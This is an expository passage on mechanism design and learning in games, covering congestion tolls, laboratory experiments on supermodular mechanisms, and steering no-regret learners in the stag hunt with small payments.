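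Their companion paper, *Stochastically stable implementation* (Cabrales and Serrano, 2011), shows that a planner can implement more rules when players make rare, equally likely mistakes. With at least five players and sufficiently varied preferences, the planner can implement any efficient rule that guarantees everyone a minimum amount of each good. The result depends on the mistakes being equally likely, which Bergin and Lipman's theorem gives reason to doubt, and players may take a very long time to reach the chosen outcome. Rules that satisfy the original two conditions work with any pattern of mistakes.

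### Tolls equal to the harm done to others

Sandholm's road planner sees only how many cars use each street, so the planner can't check that each driver follows instructions. For that reason, the planner doesn't ask drivers how much they value their trips and then assign them routes.

In the earlier example with two roads, the first always takes 60 minutes and the second takes 60*u* minutes, where *u* is its share of drivers. Without a toll, imitation sends everyone to the second. An extra driver there delays the others on that road by a total of 60*u* minutes. If the toll equals that delay, measured in minutes, travel time and toll add up to 120*u* minutes. This is more than the first road's 60 minutes when *u* is above one half and less when it is below, so drivers settle at the even split, which is efficient.

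The toll turns the road network into a potential game whose potential is the negative of total travel time. Each switch that benefits a driver therefore also reduces total travel time. Sandholm proved that traffic converges to the efficient pattern from any starting point under any smooth adjustment process in which growth rates are positively correlated with payoffs and play rests only at Nash equilibria. The replicator dynamic can also rest at other states, but it still converges to the efficient pattern if every route is in use at the start. The theorem also requires that the cost of a trip on each street, including the toll, rise with traffic.

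The planner needs to know how traffic slows each street, but not how many people want to drive or what the efficient pattern is. Each toll depends only on the number of cars on that street. Once traffic has settled, the planner can fix the tolls at their current level, though in general this works only until demand changes.

The tolls don't have to raise money. At the even split, the planner can charge each driver on the second road 15 minutes' worth and pay each driver on the first the same amount. Everyone then bears a cost equivalent to 45 minutes.

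### Do people learn these mechanisms?

In an experiment that Cabrales and Serrano cite, a mechanism similar to theirs produced the desired outcome 80% of the time. The standard mechanism did much worse when the planner could not punish dissenters.

In *When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria?*, Chen and Gazzale (2004) studied a two-player mechanism for a firm whose production harms a neighbour. The firm names the per-unit compensation that the neighbour receives, and the neighbour names the per-unit tax that the firm pays. Both can also pay a penalty that grows with the square of the difference between these two prices. The firm then decides how much to produce. In equilibrium, both name a price of 16 and the firm produces the efficient amount.

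The rate of the neighbour's penalty doesn't affect the equilibrium, but it affects how the neighbour responds to the firm. At a rate of 20 or more, neither player ever wants to lower their price when the other raises theirs. Games with this property are called supermodular games, and if such a game has only one equilibrium, a wide range of learning rules lead to it.

Chen and Gazzale ran 27 sessions with 324 people, who played 60 rounds in randomly matched pairs and could name any whole-number price from 0 to 40. The table shows the last 20 rounds of the four conditions in which the firm's penalty rate was 20.

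| Neighbour's penalty rate | Firm names 16 | Firm names 15–17 | Neighbour names 16 | Neighbour names 15–17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3% | 29.8% | 6.2% | 30.2% |
| 18 | 13.3% | 45.6% | 19.8% | 60.6% |
| 20 | 24.5% | 47.8% | 27.5% | 57.8% |
| 40 | 21.7% | 44.2% | 32.1% | 65.0% |

Raising the rate from 0 to 18 or 20 brought both players significantly closer to equilibrium, but results did not differ significantly between 18 and 20 or between 20 and 40. A rate close to the threshold therefore worked about as well as one above it. Continuous best-reply adjustment converges even at a rate of 0, so stability under that rule was a poor guide to how people would behave. Even in the best conditions, people named the exact equilibrium price less than a third of the time, although missing it by one unit cost them about a cent or less.

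Chen and Gazzale report a similar pattern in earlier experiments on public goods, which everyone can use whether or not they paid. Theodore Groves and John Ledyard's mechanism charges people more if their requests differ from the average request of the others. Groups converged reliably to the efficient equilibrium when this penalty was high, but did not seem to converge when it was far below the supermodular threshold.

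*Learning dynamics for mechanism design* (Paul Healy, 2006) compared five public-goods mechanisms in the laboratory. A simple model in which people best-reply to what others did in recent rounds matched the participants' behaviour well. A planner could use such a model to screen out mechanisms that people are unlikely to learn.

### Steering learners with small payments

Tolls must continue indefinitely because the efficient traffic pattern is not an equilibrium without them. If the planner's target is already an equilibrium, temporary payments may be enough. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2024) studied how little a planner can pay to move no-regret learners to such a target.

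In the stag hunt, suppose the planner promises 4 to anyone who hunts stag while the other player hunts hare. Hunting stag then always earns 4 and hunting hare always earns 3, so a player's total regret equals the number of rounds in which they hunted hare. If total regret after *n* rounds is at most √*n*, each player hunts hare at most 100 times in 10,000 rounds. The planner therefore pays in at most 200 rounds, which comes to at most 800 in total, or 0.08 per round. Over a million rounds, the limit is 0.008 per round. Once both players always hunt stag, the planner keeps the promise in place but pays nothing.

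Total payments may have to keep growing, however slowly. Suppose the planner can spend only 800 in total, however long the game lasts. The no-regret condition allows the players' total regret to grow without limit, so one player could hunt stag and the other hare until the money is gone. Both could then return to hunting hare, which is still an equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues proved that no fixed total budget is enough in general, but that steering is possible with an average payment that goes to zero.

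The payments needed also depend on what the planner can observe. If the planner sees the players' full strategies, payments with a constant upper limit in each round are enough. In games with several moves, the planner may see only the moves that players actually made, and the largest payment may then have to grow with the length of the game.

Steering players to a mixed equilibrium is harder, because small payments for particular actions break the players' indifference instead of protecting the equilibrium. A planner who can also send private advice, like the referee in a correlated equilibrium, can avoid this problem by paying players to follow it, since following the advice is a pure strategy.
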